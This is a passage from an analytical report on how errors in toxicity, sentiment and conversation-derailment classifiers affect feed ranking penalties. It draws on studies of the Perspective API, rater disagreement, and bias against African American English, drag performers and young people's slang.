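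That limit is too pessimistic for a harm penalty because p stays between 0 and 1, so the classifier's error can't shift a post's score by more than λ. But the limit may also be too optimistic, because El-Mhamdi and Hoang's main results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. A classifier can greatly understate the harm only in a harmful post, so the posts that gain most from its errors are ones the platform least wants to show. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst-case analysis also has this feature, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption.

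The optimiser's curse describes the same selection from the perspective of someone reading the estimates. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler showed that the option with the highest estimated value tends to disappoint, even if each estimate is unbiased. In their example, quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, which is also the expected disappointment. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, a pattern that still held after Smith and Winkler corrected their figures in 2007. It is therefore worst in a dense region of the feed, where the true values are close together.

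*Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) found that an advertising recommender tends to overestimate the click rates of the ads it selects. Suppose two ads each have a true click rate of 0.5, and the model predicts 0.4 or 0.6 for each with equal probability. The system picks the ad with the higher prediction, which is 0.6 three times out of four, so the average prediction for the chosen ad is 0.55. A harm penalty reverses this bias because the feed favors low scores. If two posts each have a 50% chance of being hostile and the classifier scores them in the same way, the feed picks the post with the lower score, which averages 0.45. The scores therefore understate how harmful the posts in the feed are, even if the classifier is well calibrated on the whole pool.

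Fan and colleagues correct the predictions by shrinking them towards their average, which leaves the order of the ads unchanged. In S = E − λp, however, shrinking every p by the same factor is equivalent to lowering λ, so the correction changes the feed. It reduces the influence of a noisy classifier, but cannot separate harmful posts that the classifier missed from harmless ones.

### When scores run high or low

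The errors considered so far vary from post to post, but classifiers also make systematic ones. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, had crowdworkers label about 3,460 comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube and compared the labels with scores from Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity classifier. The scores were too high on all three platforms. Fewer than half of the comments that Perspective scored at 0.5 were toxic by the workers' majority vote. YouTube comments with that score were more likely to be toxic than Reddit or Twitter comments with the same score. In May 2022 Perspective changed and began to give many comments much lower scores.

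The effect on a feed depends on the form of the error. If the score is p = a + bh, where h is the quantity the classifier is meant to estimate, a subtractive penalty with weight λ takes the same λa from every post, so the constant a doesn't change the ranking. The slope b has the same effect as a different λ. A platform that used Perspective with a fixed λ through May 2022 could therefore have weakened its penalty unintentionally. If a platform instead flags posts that score above a threshold, a matters too, because lower scores mean fewer flags. According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, how far Facebook reduces a post's distribution may also depend on how confident its systems are in their prediction.

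If a is higher for one group of writers than for another, it no longer cancels out. *How AI Fails* (2025) compared toxicity scores for posts in African American English and Standard American English. Most of the Standard American English posts scored very close to 0, while the median for African American English was around 0.05. On the invented platform at λ = 0.5, a shift of 0.05 would lower each of the group's posts by 0.025 points, or 250 places. A count of wrongful flags would not reveal this loss, because the shift is small compared with a flagging threshold of 0.7.

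### Several classifiers, one mistake

A platform rarely has just one penalty. Cunningham and colleagues report that a full ranking formula often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments. If toxicity, sentiment and conflict classifiers all subtract from a post's score, their errors add up. For three classifiers with the same λ and the same standard deviation of error σ, the standard deviation of the total is

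λσ√(3 + 6r)

where r is the correlation between any two classifiers' errors. With independent errors the total is 1.7λσ, and with r = 0.8 it is 2.8λσ. Correlation is likely when classifiers learn from similar comments and react to the same words. Splitting one λ three ways averages the errors instead of adding them, but this helps much less when the classifiers are alike. It reduces the noise by 42% if the errors are independent and by only 7% at r = 0.8. Discounts compound even faster, since three separate halvings leave a post with an eighth of its score.

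Demoting only posts that two classifiers both flag can reduce wrongful demotions but spread the remaining ones less evenly across groups of writers. If the invented platform adds a second classifier with the same error rates, and the two classifiers' errors are independent within each group, wrongful demotions drop from 570 to 43. About 21 of those posts come from the group with the higher error rate (15% of 15% of 950) and about 21 from everyone else (5% of 5% of 8,550), so the group's share of wrongful demotions rises from 25% to 50%. If the two classifiers always make the same errors, all 570 posts are still demoted.

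### "Demoting on Integrity Signals is not enough"

A leaked Facebook note argues that a classifier whose scores serve as "integrity signals", or signs of harm, can be too weak for demoting posts but still good enough for evaluating a change to the ranking. The comments under the note date from July 2019. The note is not in the directory of released documents that Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues published as *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, so outsiders know it from quoted excerpts.

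According to the note, Facebook had no model that captured even a majority of harms. In a passage that Kissane quotes in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, the note estimates that Facebook acted on about 2% of hate speech and would struggle to exceed 10–20% in the short to medium term. But when a team changed the ranking, the note says, "even with low precision and recall, we can get a decent sense" of whether hate speech or misinformation had increased. It adds that Facebook could not demote that content in a targeted way without significant collateral damage, and that policy concerns would often have blocked such demotions anyway. If this is right, a weak classifier is more useful for rejecting ranking changes that spread harm than for correcting their effects post by post.

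Simple arithmetic supports the claim about launches. If π is the share of posts that are hostile, R the recall and f the false positive rate, the share of posts flagged is

q = Rπ + f(1 − π)

If a ranking change raises the share of hostile posts, π, by Δ without changing recall, R, or the false-positive rate, f, the flagged share rises by (R − f)Δ. On the invented platform, f is 6% overall, so a rise in hostile posts from 5% to 6% raises the number of flags per 10,000 posts from 970 to 1,044. In a test with a million independently sampled posts on each side, that difference is about 17 times its standard error, although most of the flags are wrong. With a recall of 20%, the test would need about 20 times as many posts to give an equally clear result. False positives occur on both sides of the comparison and largely cancel out, but this does not help a person whose post is wrongly demoted.

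In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a classifier flagged 314 of 4,000 online comments, almost exactly the 316 that human raters had marked as toxic. But 118 of the flags (38%) were wrong, and the classifier missed 120 toxic comments.

False positives and misses balance only at a particular base rate. On the invented platform, that rate is 23% hostile posts; at 5%, there are 570 false positives and 100 misses. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran into this problem when it compared online communities. In a sample from polarised communities that argue about AI, its detector made 25 false positives and 22 misses. In general AI communities, where toxicity is rarer, the detector flagged 3.1% of posts, while human raters flagged 1.8%. Correcting the overcount widened the estimated gap between the two kinds of community, but the correction is imprecise because the raters found only seven toxic posts in the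 general sample.

A classifier used only for measurement can also have a much lower threshold. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) ran Perspective on about 20 million Hindi posts to measure the outcome of a ranking experiment, and counted every score above 0.2 as toxic to miss as few toxic posts as possible. The false alarms this causes are tolerable when comparing groups of users, but they would be much harder to justify if each one led to someone's post being demoted.

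The argument fails if the launch changes the error rates. Suppose a new ranking doubles the dialect group's share of harmless posts from 10% to 20% and adds no hostility. The overall false positive rate rises to 7%, and flags rise from 970 to 1,065, a larger increase than when hostility rose by a fifth. A team that trusted the count would reject a harmless change because it gave the group more readers. Conversely, if hostile posts rise from 5% to 6% but shift towards sarcasm, and recall falls to 65%, the count drops to 954 and the launch looks like an improvement.

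Conversation length can have a similar effect. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that when Claude models labelled comments for toxicity, false positives became more common deeper in a thread. A launch that showed people more of each conversation could therefore appear to increase toxicity. Human labels from both arms of the test would reveal all these shifts. Wu and Resnick advise against using a classifier trained on other data to estimate how common something is unless people have labelled a sample.

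Classifier errors also affect recommendations at the level of the account. Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg's Immoderate Proposal* argues that a 10–20% error rate in spotting misinformation becomes very small for people who share dozens of false posts. Averaging removes random errors, but not consistent ones. Suppose the invented platform demotes any account with at least 10 flags in 50 posts, and every post is harmless. At a false positive rate of 5%, it would demote about one account in 6,000. At 15%, it would demote about one in five.

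Whether a weak classifier is fit to demote single posts depends on how common the harm is. On the invented platform, demotion removes 120 hostile posts from the top along with 57 harmless ones, which many platforms would accept. Facebook (2021) put hate speech at 0.05% of views. At that base rate, the same classifier would remove about 50 harmless posts from the top for each hostile one. For it to remove equal numbers of each, its false positive rate would have to fall from 6% to about 0.1%. Facebook's figure describes what people saw after removals and demotions, so the posts entering its ranking probably contained more hate speech, but they would have to contain about 50 times as much for the current classifier to remove equal numbers.

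Precision also depends on what the platform wants to demote. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* checked 100 flagged Weibo posts by hand and found that 68 were direct hostility, such as slurs and personal attacks, 30 were harsh criticism of groups, companies or fictional characters, and two were benign. The precision is 98% for a platform that wants to demote both hostility and harsh criticism, and 68% for one that wants to demote only direct hostility.

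Other Facebook employees disputed that leaving posts alone was the cautious choice. In *What is Collateral Damage?*, an August 2019 memo that Kissane also quotes, an employee argued that if integrity staff held back because of poor precision, Facebook's own mechanics would go on promoting hate speech and misinformation. A 2020 post argued that because the feed scores every post, "there is no such thing as inaction on Feed". This is a good argument against doing nothing, but the note points to another option, changing the ranking that favours hostile posts. If a new formula gave hostile posts on the invented platform the same 10% chance of reaching the top as harmless ones, 50 hostile posts would join 950 harmless ones there. Hostile posts would make up 5% of the top posts, compared with 3.3% under the penalty, but no harmless post would lose its place because of a false flag.

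## What do these classifiers measure, and how accurate are they?

The calculations above assumed that a post's correct harm score, h, is known, but nobody can observe it directly. Instead, developers ask people to rate a sample of posts and train a classifier to predict their ratings. The classifier's measured accuracy is how closely it agrees with those ratings, so it depends on who the raters are and how the developers asked the question.

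### How Perspective learned to score toxicity

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective in 2017 as a free service. A website sends it a comment and gets back a number from 0 to 1. According to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, more than 1,000 partners have used it, almost two billion times a day.

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces how Jigsaw built the main toxicity model. Jigsaw collected comments, some of them from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles, and paid crowdworkers to rate each one on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten people rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label. If seven raters in ten object to a comment, for example, the model is trained to return about 0.7 for similar text. The score estimates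 how likely a reader is to object, not how severe the comment is, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half of readers miss.

Jigsaw trained a second set of models on 16 million comments that New York Times moderators had reviewed. These models predict the newspaper's decisions, with scores such as "unsubstantial" and "likely to reject". Rieder and Skop report that other news sites use the "likely to reject" score, so the newspaper's standards affect what readers see on those sites.

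The current model dates from 2022. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a single neural network for many languages, trained on 38 million labelled comments. On Jigsaw's own test comments it scored 0.977 out of 1 for English and 0.794 for Indonesian. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, who surveyed 241 papers that use or study the tool, argue that such results prove little. The test labels usually come from the same rating scheme as the training labels, so a high score shows that the model has learned the scheme. On tweets by members of the US Congress, which other researchers had coded for political incivility, its best F1 was 0.33. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.)

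The instructions given to raters also differ from the published definition. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make someone leave the discussion. The instructions required only one of these conditions, so a rude comment that drives nobody away counts as toxic in the training data. Hartmann and colleagues doubt that toxicity reliably drives people away, because people in one experiment spent less time on social media when toxic posts were removed from their feeds.

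In April 2024 Jigsaw added experimental "bridging" attributes, which score good qualities such as curiosity and nuance, according to Hi-Network's *Google's Jigsaw subsidiary adds AI tools to build a nicer internet* (2024). *Bridging Comments Benchmark Dataset*, by Wheelock, Friedman and colleagues, describes a related test set of 11,973 comments from news sites. Four annotators from a pool of seven rated each comment. Because the qualities are rare, the team first used a model to find likely examples, so the test set probably contains few examples of the kinds of curiosity or respect that the model missed.

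Perspective shuts down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason and offers no help with switching to another tool. A platform that subtracts λp will then need a new source of p and a new λ to match it. Researchers will no longer be able to repeat earlier measurements. Repeating them was already unreliable because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a log of the changes or letting users stay on an older version. When one team rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million pieces of text as a fixed reference.

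### Who objects to what

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) measured how much raters agree about toxicity. In the study, 17,280 people in the United States rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale, with five ratings per comment. All five raters chose the same point for only 15% of comments. When all five found a comment toxic, they chose the same reasons from a list that included insult, threat and profanity in only 0.4% of cases.

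These figures overstate disagreement in an ordinary feed because the team chose more comments from the range of Perspective scores where agreement was lowest in a pilot, and left out most of the clearly harmless posts.

The team then estimated how each trait in a rater's background changes the odds of calling a comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant.

| Rater | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
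|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 |
| Has seen others targeted | Has not | 0.78 |

An odds ratio of 1.64 means that if someone in the comparison group objects to 20% of comments, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ rater objects to about 29%. Gender made no significant difference. A developer who recruits few raters who have experienced harassment will therefore tend to get lower toxicity labels for the same comments.

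Only about half of the comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or above had a median rating of "moderately toxic" or worse from these raters. A review of 100 comments that it had badly overrated found that 82 contained swearing that the raters did not mind, such as "holy shit, you are perfect!", which scored 0.83. Of 100 comments that it had badly underrated, 39 were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people. Instagram's warning for hurtful comments appeared for only 41 of 150 comments that raters had found very toxic, but for none of 50 harmless ones. Both companies have since changed their models, so these scores are out of date, but newer models must still be trained on ratings from people who disagree with one another.

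### "Toxicity" and "health" as terms

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "toxic" itself. In a pilot, Kumar and colleagues asked separate groups what makes a comment "toxic", "hateful" or "offensive", and "toxic" drew the widest range of answers, including that the comment was off-topic. *Examining the Use of the Words "Health" and "Toxicity" in Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) summarises a critique by Gibson, Docherty and Gillespie, who studied interviews with volunteer moderators of Facebook groups. The moderators used "toxic" for an exchange, a person or a whole group, and one knew the word only from talk about romantic relationships. Gibson and colleagues argue that the language of health makes a moral judgement sound like a diagnosis, and lets a platform appear to be diagnosing a problem that it may have helped cause.

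*Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations*, by Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues, describes a dataset of about 44,000 comments. Crowdworkers labelled each comment "healthy" or "unhealthy" and marked whether it had any of six possible faults, including sarcasm and condescension. If a platform trained a classifier on the sarcasm label and used its output as a penalty, a joke mocking a politician could reach fewer readers even though it hurt nobody.

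Asking narrower questions, such as whether a comment threatens someone, makes it clearer what a penalty is for but doesn't remove the disagreement among raters. The raters in Kumar's study agreed more often on whether a comment was toxic than on which kind of toxicity it contained.

### What one accuracy figure hides

Developers often label posts by majority vote and measure a classifier's accuracy against those labels. But when readers disagree about a post, a single verdict of "toxic" or "not toxic" can match the views of only one group, at best the larger one. Suppose 80 posts out of 100 offend 5% of readers and the other 20 offend 60%. A classifier that always matches the majority is 100% accurate by the usual measure, but it agrees with individual readers 88% of the time overall and only 60% of the time on the 20 posts it flags.

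A majority vote can also override the judgment of a smaller group. If a post offends 80% of a group that makes up a fifth of readers, and 20% of everyone else, only 32% of readers object and the post is labeled "not toxic". A classifier that predicts this label is scored as correct, even though most of the group objects to the post.

A developer can avoid the vote by training the classifier to predict q itself. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* reports that Jigsaw released the separate ratings of almost 9,000 people in 2021, and these ratings make such training easier. But a score of 0.5 can then mean either that half of readers object, or that the model assigns equal probability to nearly everyone objecting and nearly no one objecting. The formula S = E − λp subtracts 0.5λ in both cases. That is the intended penalty in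 the first case, but in the second it is too large or too small by almost 0.5λ, and the platform doesn't know which.

Kumar and colleagues also tried giving each person their own threshold. Individual thresholds matched people's wishes about what to see 68% of the time, compared with 37% for the best single threshold. Thresholds for whole demographic groups improved accuracy by at most a fifth, so individual taste mattered more than membership in any one group. The gain from individual thresholds is probably overstated, because the team appears to have chosen and tested each threshold on the same 20 or so ratings.

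### Negative tone is not harm

A sentiment classifier can be accurate and still be a poor guide to harm. Consider three invented posts:

- "My mother died on Tuesday and I can't stop crying."
- "Third week without heating, and the landlord won't answer."
- "My coach hit me when I was twelve, and the club knew."

A perfect sentiment classifier would correctly label all three as negative. A penalty on negative tone would then lower them relative to the council post, which mocks half a town but opens with "So glad". Making the classifier more accurate wouldn't help, because it would already have labelled the three correctly.

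Predicting the reader's emotion, as with Facebook's p(anger), has a similar weakness. Many readers of the third post would be angry, but at the club. Looking for a more specific emotion doesn't help either. Wheelock and colleagues define "moral outrage" as anger, disgust or frustration at people who seem to violate the author's ethical standards. Both the post about the coach and a post by someone inventing a scandal could fit that definition.

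Tone carries some information about harm, as Facebook found with angry reactions, so a tone penalty could lower the average toxicity of a feed. But it would do so partly by demoting posts from people with bad news. Toxicity classifiers also sometimes mistake negativity for toxicity. Of the 100 comments that Perspective overrated in Kumar's study, six were merely negative, such as "Song sucks".

### Forecasting whether a conversation will turn hostile

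Conflict is not always harmful either. On Change My View, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum bans rudeness, but a conflict classifier that penalised all disagreement would still penalise the whole forum.

A platform might want to act before an argument turns abusive. Researchers call this turn "derailment" and have tested forecasts of it since 2018 with a task named Conversations Gone Awry. A model processes a conversation one comment at a time and can raise an alarm after each. It succeeds if it raises an alarm before a personal attack, or raises none in a conversation without an attack. The largest dataset has about 20,000 Change My View conversations. Moderators removed the final comment for rudeness or hostility in half of them, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

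*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on this dataset. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) added the first comparison with people and a method for reducing false alarms.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT, a model from 2019 | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% |
| Gemma2 9B, the best of the 13 | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% |
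| Gemma2 9B with Kim's method | 70.9% | 68.4% | 26.7% |
| People, after practice (84 conversations) | about 70% | 55.6% | 15.6% |

Forecasting an attack is harder than labelling a text because the attack hasn't happened yet and could come at any point. Each training conversation also has only one label, for how it ended, so developers train the model on the text just before the final comment. Kim and colleagues argue that this trains the model to detect tension in the moment rather than where a conversation is heading. In a test that supports their argument, Tran and colleagues removed a model's ability to use the earlier conversation, and its accuracy changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points.

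Kim's nine volunteers played the task as a game, revealing one comment at a time. On the same conversations, Gemma2 had a false positive rate of 36.2%, more than twice the volunteers' rate. The volunteers raised alarms at lower levels of tension, as the model measured it, so they weren't simply more cautious. They held back when they expected people to calm down. Tension fell immediately after 61% of the model's alarms but only 24% of the volunteers'.

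Kim and colleagues imitated this patience by having a language model write ten possible next replies whenever the forecasting model is about to raise an alarm. If at least eight of them look calm, the system waits for the real reply. False positives fell by about a fifth with no loss of overall accuracy, but the system also missed more attacks. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, had already improved forecasts by generating possible continuations, but their model always makes its forecast just before the last comment, so the task doesn't include choosing when to act. When Kim and colleagues averaged forecasts over simulated replies in live conversations, false positives did not fall.

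These figures would look much worse in a feed, where far fewer than half of conversations end in a personal attack. If 5% did and the error rates stayed the same, only 10% of Gemma2's alarms would be correct, or 12% with Kim's method, so about nine in ten demoted conversations would have stayed civil. The error rates might also change, because the labels reflect one forum's rules. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) extends the task to GitHub, where programmers discuss code, but *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026) describes moving such models to new settings as heavily underexplored.

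### Large language models as classifiers

With Perspective closing, many developers will turn to large language models. Developers can give a language model a new definition of harm in a written prompt, while an older classifier needs thousands of new labels to learn one.

Recent results show good agreement between classifiers and people. *Anti-AI in the Wild* gave several language models the same definition of toxicity, and GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement. It is more informative than accuracy here because only 112 of the 766 posts were toxic, so a detector that labeled every post non-toxic would have been 85% accurate but had a kappa of 0.

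Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, built language-model classifiers for values that a post might express, such as caring for others. They checked 12 of these against five human raters per post. The classifiers agreed with the raters on whether a value was present 81.2% of the time, ranging from 68.8% to 100% depending on the value. On a scale from 0 to 2, their average error was 0.45, while a single rater differed from the average of the other four by 0.61. The model was therefore closer to the average view than a typical person was. This also has a drawback for disputed posts, because a model that tracks the average view will repeat that view's mistakes about groups whose views differ.

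Models differ mostly on the posts that people find hard to judge. *ToxiFrench* (2025) tested models on French messages and found that most overestimated toxicity. All the models agreed almost perfectly with humans on the clear cases, and the differences between them came entirely from the rest. A platform that switches models should therefore expect the changes to fall mainly on borderline posts.

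Results also depend on the prompt. *SMARTER* (2025) tested prompts containing 16 examples of each category, with three random seeds, and found that results varied widely, especially for GPT-4o-mini and for hate expressed indirectly. Hartmann and colleagues write that when a model takes its definition of harm from a prompt, whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition, and that developers track changes to prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked changes to Perspective.

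Users of older classifiers make similar choices. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of comments on German newspaper sites, counted a comment as hate speech if any of Perspective's six scores passed a threshold, and tried thresholds of 0.38, 0.5 and 0.8. One of the six scores is for profanity, so swearing alone could count as hate speech.

Small models are still much cheaper to run. In *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025), DistilBERT, a small language model trained further on labelled chat messages, reached an F1 of 0.936, compared with 0.866 for GPT-4, and cost over 260 times less to run than comparable language models accessed over the internet. The accuracy comparison is weak, because the researchers tested GPT-4 on only 100 messages, and it is now an old model. The cost gap matters less when a platform can score a post's text once, at upload, as Instagram does, and a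 delay of a second or two does little harm there. It matters more for a derailment forecast, which has to run again after every reply. Kim's method also generates ten imagined replies each time the model is about to raise an alarm.

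## Why do errors fall on slang, dialect and young people's speech?

A classifier learns from people's ratings, so it is most accurate for writers who use words as its raters understood them. Teenagers, gamers, drag performers and speakers of African American English all have friendly expressions that sound hostile to outsiders, and friends can also be cruel in words that sound harmless. A classifier trained on outsiders' ratings can therefore both penalise these groups' jokes and miss the abuse they receive.

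### Where the misreadings come from

Some words are insults from one speaker and signs of pride or affection from another. HateCheck, a public set of test sentences for hate-speech classifiers, includes both the harmless "We fought hard for queer rights" and the hateful "That's only natural for a queer like you." In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) report that HateCheck's makers tested four classifiers in 2021 and found that they judged only about 18–40% of the harmless uses of slurs correctly. The same classifiers handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, which contain plenty of casual swearing but few slurs used affectionately.

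Irony reverses a sentence's meaning without changing its words. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, tested language models on messages that young people in China had rated. GPT-4o failed to detect the insult in "Actually, everyone knows whether you've worked hard or not", which contains no rude words. It also flagged "Great, been crawling around in the shadows for a long time", although the writer was only venting.

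Friends often insult each other to show that they are close. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "You're a fool", which is often banter among African Americans but which White readers may take as an insult. Players of online games tease each other in similar ways. According to *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025), "let him cook" can mean that a player who is building well deserves admiration and should be left alone, or it can mock a player who has just boasted that he will win.

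An emoji can change the meaning of a compliment. "You ate that up" praises a performance or a look. But in another of Mehta and Giunchiglia's examples, someone posts a selfie, gets that phrase followed by a skull emoji, and deletes the picture. A classifier that drops the skull, or reads it as a reference to death, will misjudge the reply.

People also respell words to get past filters. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, saw players on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, do this after the filter masked their earlier messages. But many unusual spellings have nothing to do with filters. Dorn and colleagues count "iont" (I don't) and "talmbout" (talking about) among the features of African American English on Twitter. Older classifiers often can't process such words. Chang, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation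 on Social Media Using Context*, built one that kept the 40,000 most common words and symbols in its data and replaced the rest with a single placeholder, so it couldn't distinguish a hashtag about a jailed friend from any other rare word. Newer language models break unfamiliar words into pieces, so they lose less information.

Most classifiers score one message at a time. Sabadin and colleagues imagine a message that asks a child to keep a chat secret from their mother. An older sibling planning a surprise present could send it, and so could an unknown adult, in the same words. In the Roblox study, Kaushik and Hasan recorded about 2 million messages from four games after the platform's filter had masked part of 4.3% of them. Harassment, threats and attempts to win a child's trust still got through, often because they built up over several messages that looked harmless one by one. A language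 model that read the chats in blocks of 50 messages marked 19% of the blocks as unsafe, but the researchers checked only a sample of these, so 19% is not the filter's miss rate. The recordings show masked words only as symbols, so they can't be used to count the harmless messages that the filter masked.

Adults label most training data, and they often disagree with teenagers about which remarks are hurtful. If a parent lectures a child and says the criticism is only for the child's own good, the child may feel attacked even though an adult may consider the lecture ordinary.

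Words and phrases also change meaning after developers have gathered their training data, and a classifier scores them by their old meanings until developers update it. "Is it acoustic?" used to be a plain question and is now a taunt that plays on the word "autistic". "L" first meant a loss in a game and became a way to belittle someone.

### African American English and drag queens

The earliest measurements concerned African American English, a variety of English with its own regular grammar. According to Sabadin and colleagues' summary, Sap and colleagues (2019) found that raters of widely used hate-speech datasets tended to label tweets with features of the dialect as toxic, and that classifiers trained on those labels repeated the pattern. Tweets in the dialect were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled "offensive". In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained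 five classifiers, each on a different set of labelled tweets, and all five predicted abuse substantially more often in African American English than in Standard American English.

Part of the problem was how people had labelled the tweets. Raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap's team told them its likely dialect. Sap and colleagues (2022) later found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on those raters' labels would be more likely to penalise Black writers and to miss abuse aimed at them.

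Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, similarly found that a widely used toxicity-scoring service rated a significant number of prominent American drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The drag queens' tweets contained "mock impoliteness", playful insults that help LGBTQ people cope with hostility. Toxicity scores mostly measure rudeness, so they can also miss a white nationalist who argues politely for excluding people.

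Later tests have found the same dialect gap. In *How AI Fails*, toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, gave African American English average scores 1.8 times as high as Standard American English for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". The ratios are large partly because the Standard American English scores were close to zero.

Dorn and colleagues studied errors in emotion classification. They collected 2.7 million tweets posted in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014, measured how many features of African American English each one contained, and had people label the emotions in 875 of them. Only African American speakers of the dialect labeled the tweets with many such features. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, found anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets in general American English and in 60% of those in African American English. A feed that demoted every post SpanEmo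 marked as angry would therefore demote more than twice as large a share of non-angry posts in African American English as in general American English.

Profanity explains some of these errors. In "some random-ass bar", "ass" only adds emphasis, but such features influenced the models and the outside annotators more than the African American annotators. The exact rates are uncertain because only three annotators were African American. The tweets are also more than a decade old, although their age is less likely to explain why several kinds of model made the same mistake.

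### Grief and aggression in Chicago

A series of studies led from Columbia University examined young people's tweets written in dialect and local slang. The research was meant to help violence-prevention workers notice online quarrels that might end in shootings, not to rank posts. *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence* (Patton, McKeown and colleagues, 2016) began with 800 tweets from the network of a 17-year-old girl in a Chicago gang. The tweets ran from the day a friend died, in March 2014, until shortly after her own death in April.

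The team hired two young men from a Chicago neighbourhood with high rates of violence to translate the tweets. They explained the slang and emoji, described the tone and wrote down their first reactions. Social work researchers used these translations to sort the tweets into 26 themes, and later into aggression, grief and everything else. Two students who applied the final categories agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.62. In *Automatically Processing Tweets from Gang-Involved Youth*, Blevins, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2016) built a first classifier from this material.

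Chang and colleagues enlarged the collection to 4,936 tweets, of which 329 were aggressive and 734 expressed loss. Their best classifier had an F1 score of 0.76 for loss but only 0.42 for aggression. Its precision for aggression was 38%, so about six in ten of the tweets it marked as aggressive were not.

One tweet mourned a lost friend in a string of swear words. An older type of classifier labelled it as aggression, while the best one correctly labelled it as grief. People in the network used a devil-face emoji both to threaten and to show anger at a death. Classifiers could also miss aggression. One tweet seemed to be about getting high, but the person named in it was a dead member of a rival gang, and the annotators had labelled it as aggression. The classifier detected the aggression only when it had information about the author's earlier tweets and contacts.

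Patton, Rambow and colleagues (2018), in *Expressions of loss predict aggressive comments on Twitter among gang-involved youth*, found more aggressive tweets in the two days after expressions of loss. *A human-machine partnered approach for identifying social media signals* puts the increase at 13% on the first day and 21% on the second. An outreach worker could use that pattern to decide whom to call, but a ranking penalty based on it would mostly hit grieving people's tweets that are not aggressive. If 6.7% of tweets are normally aggressive, as in Chang's data, a 21% rise brings the share to only about 8%.

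### What adults and models miss in young people's language

Mehta, who was first author on the study of Generation Alpha (people born from 2010 onwards), was herself a student at a Californian middle school. She and Giunchiglia collected 100 expressions from games, social media and video platforms. They asked 24 young people aged 11–14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four language models what each expression meant, how its meaning varied with context and what harm it might cause.

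| Group | Basic meaning | Meaning in context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people aged 11–14 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Professional moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Claude | 68% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 52% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 49% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 58% | 42% | 33% |

The models did about as well as the moderators at recognising harm, so a platform that had moderators review the posts its model was unsure about would gain little. Claude, the best of the four, recognised 76% of direct risks such as open bullying, 49% of those disguised as jokes or slang, and 42% of those that depended on a recent change of meaning.

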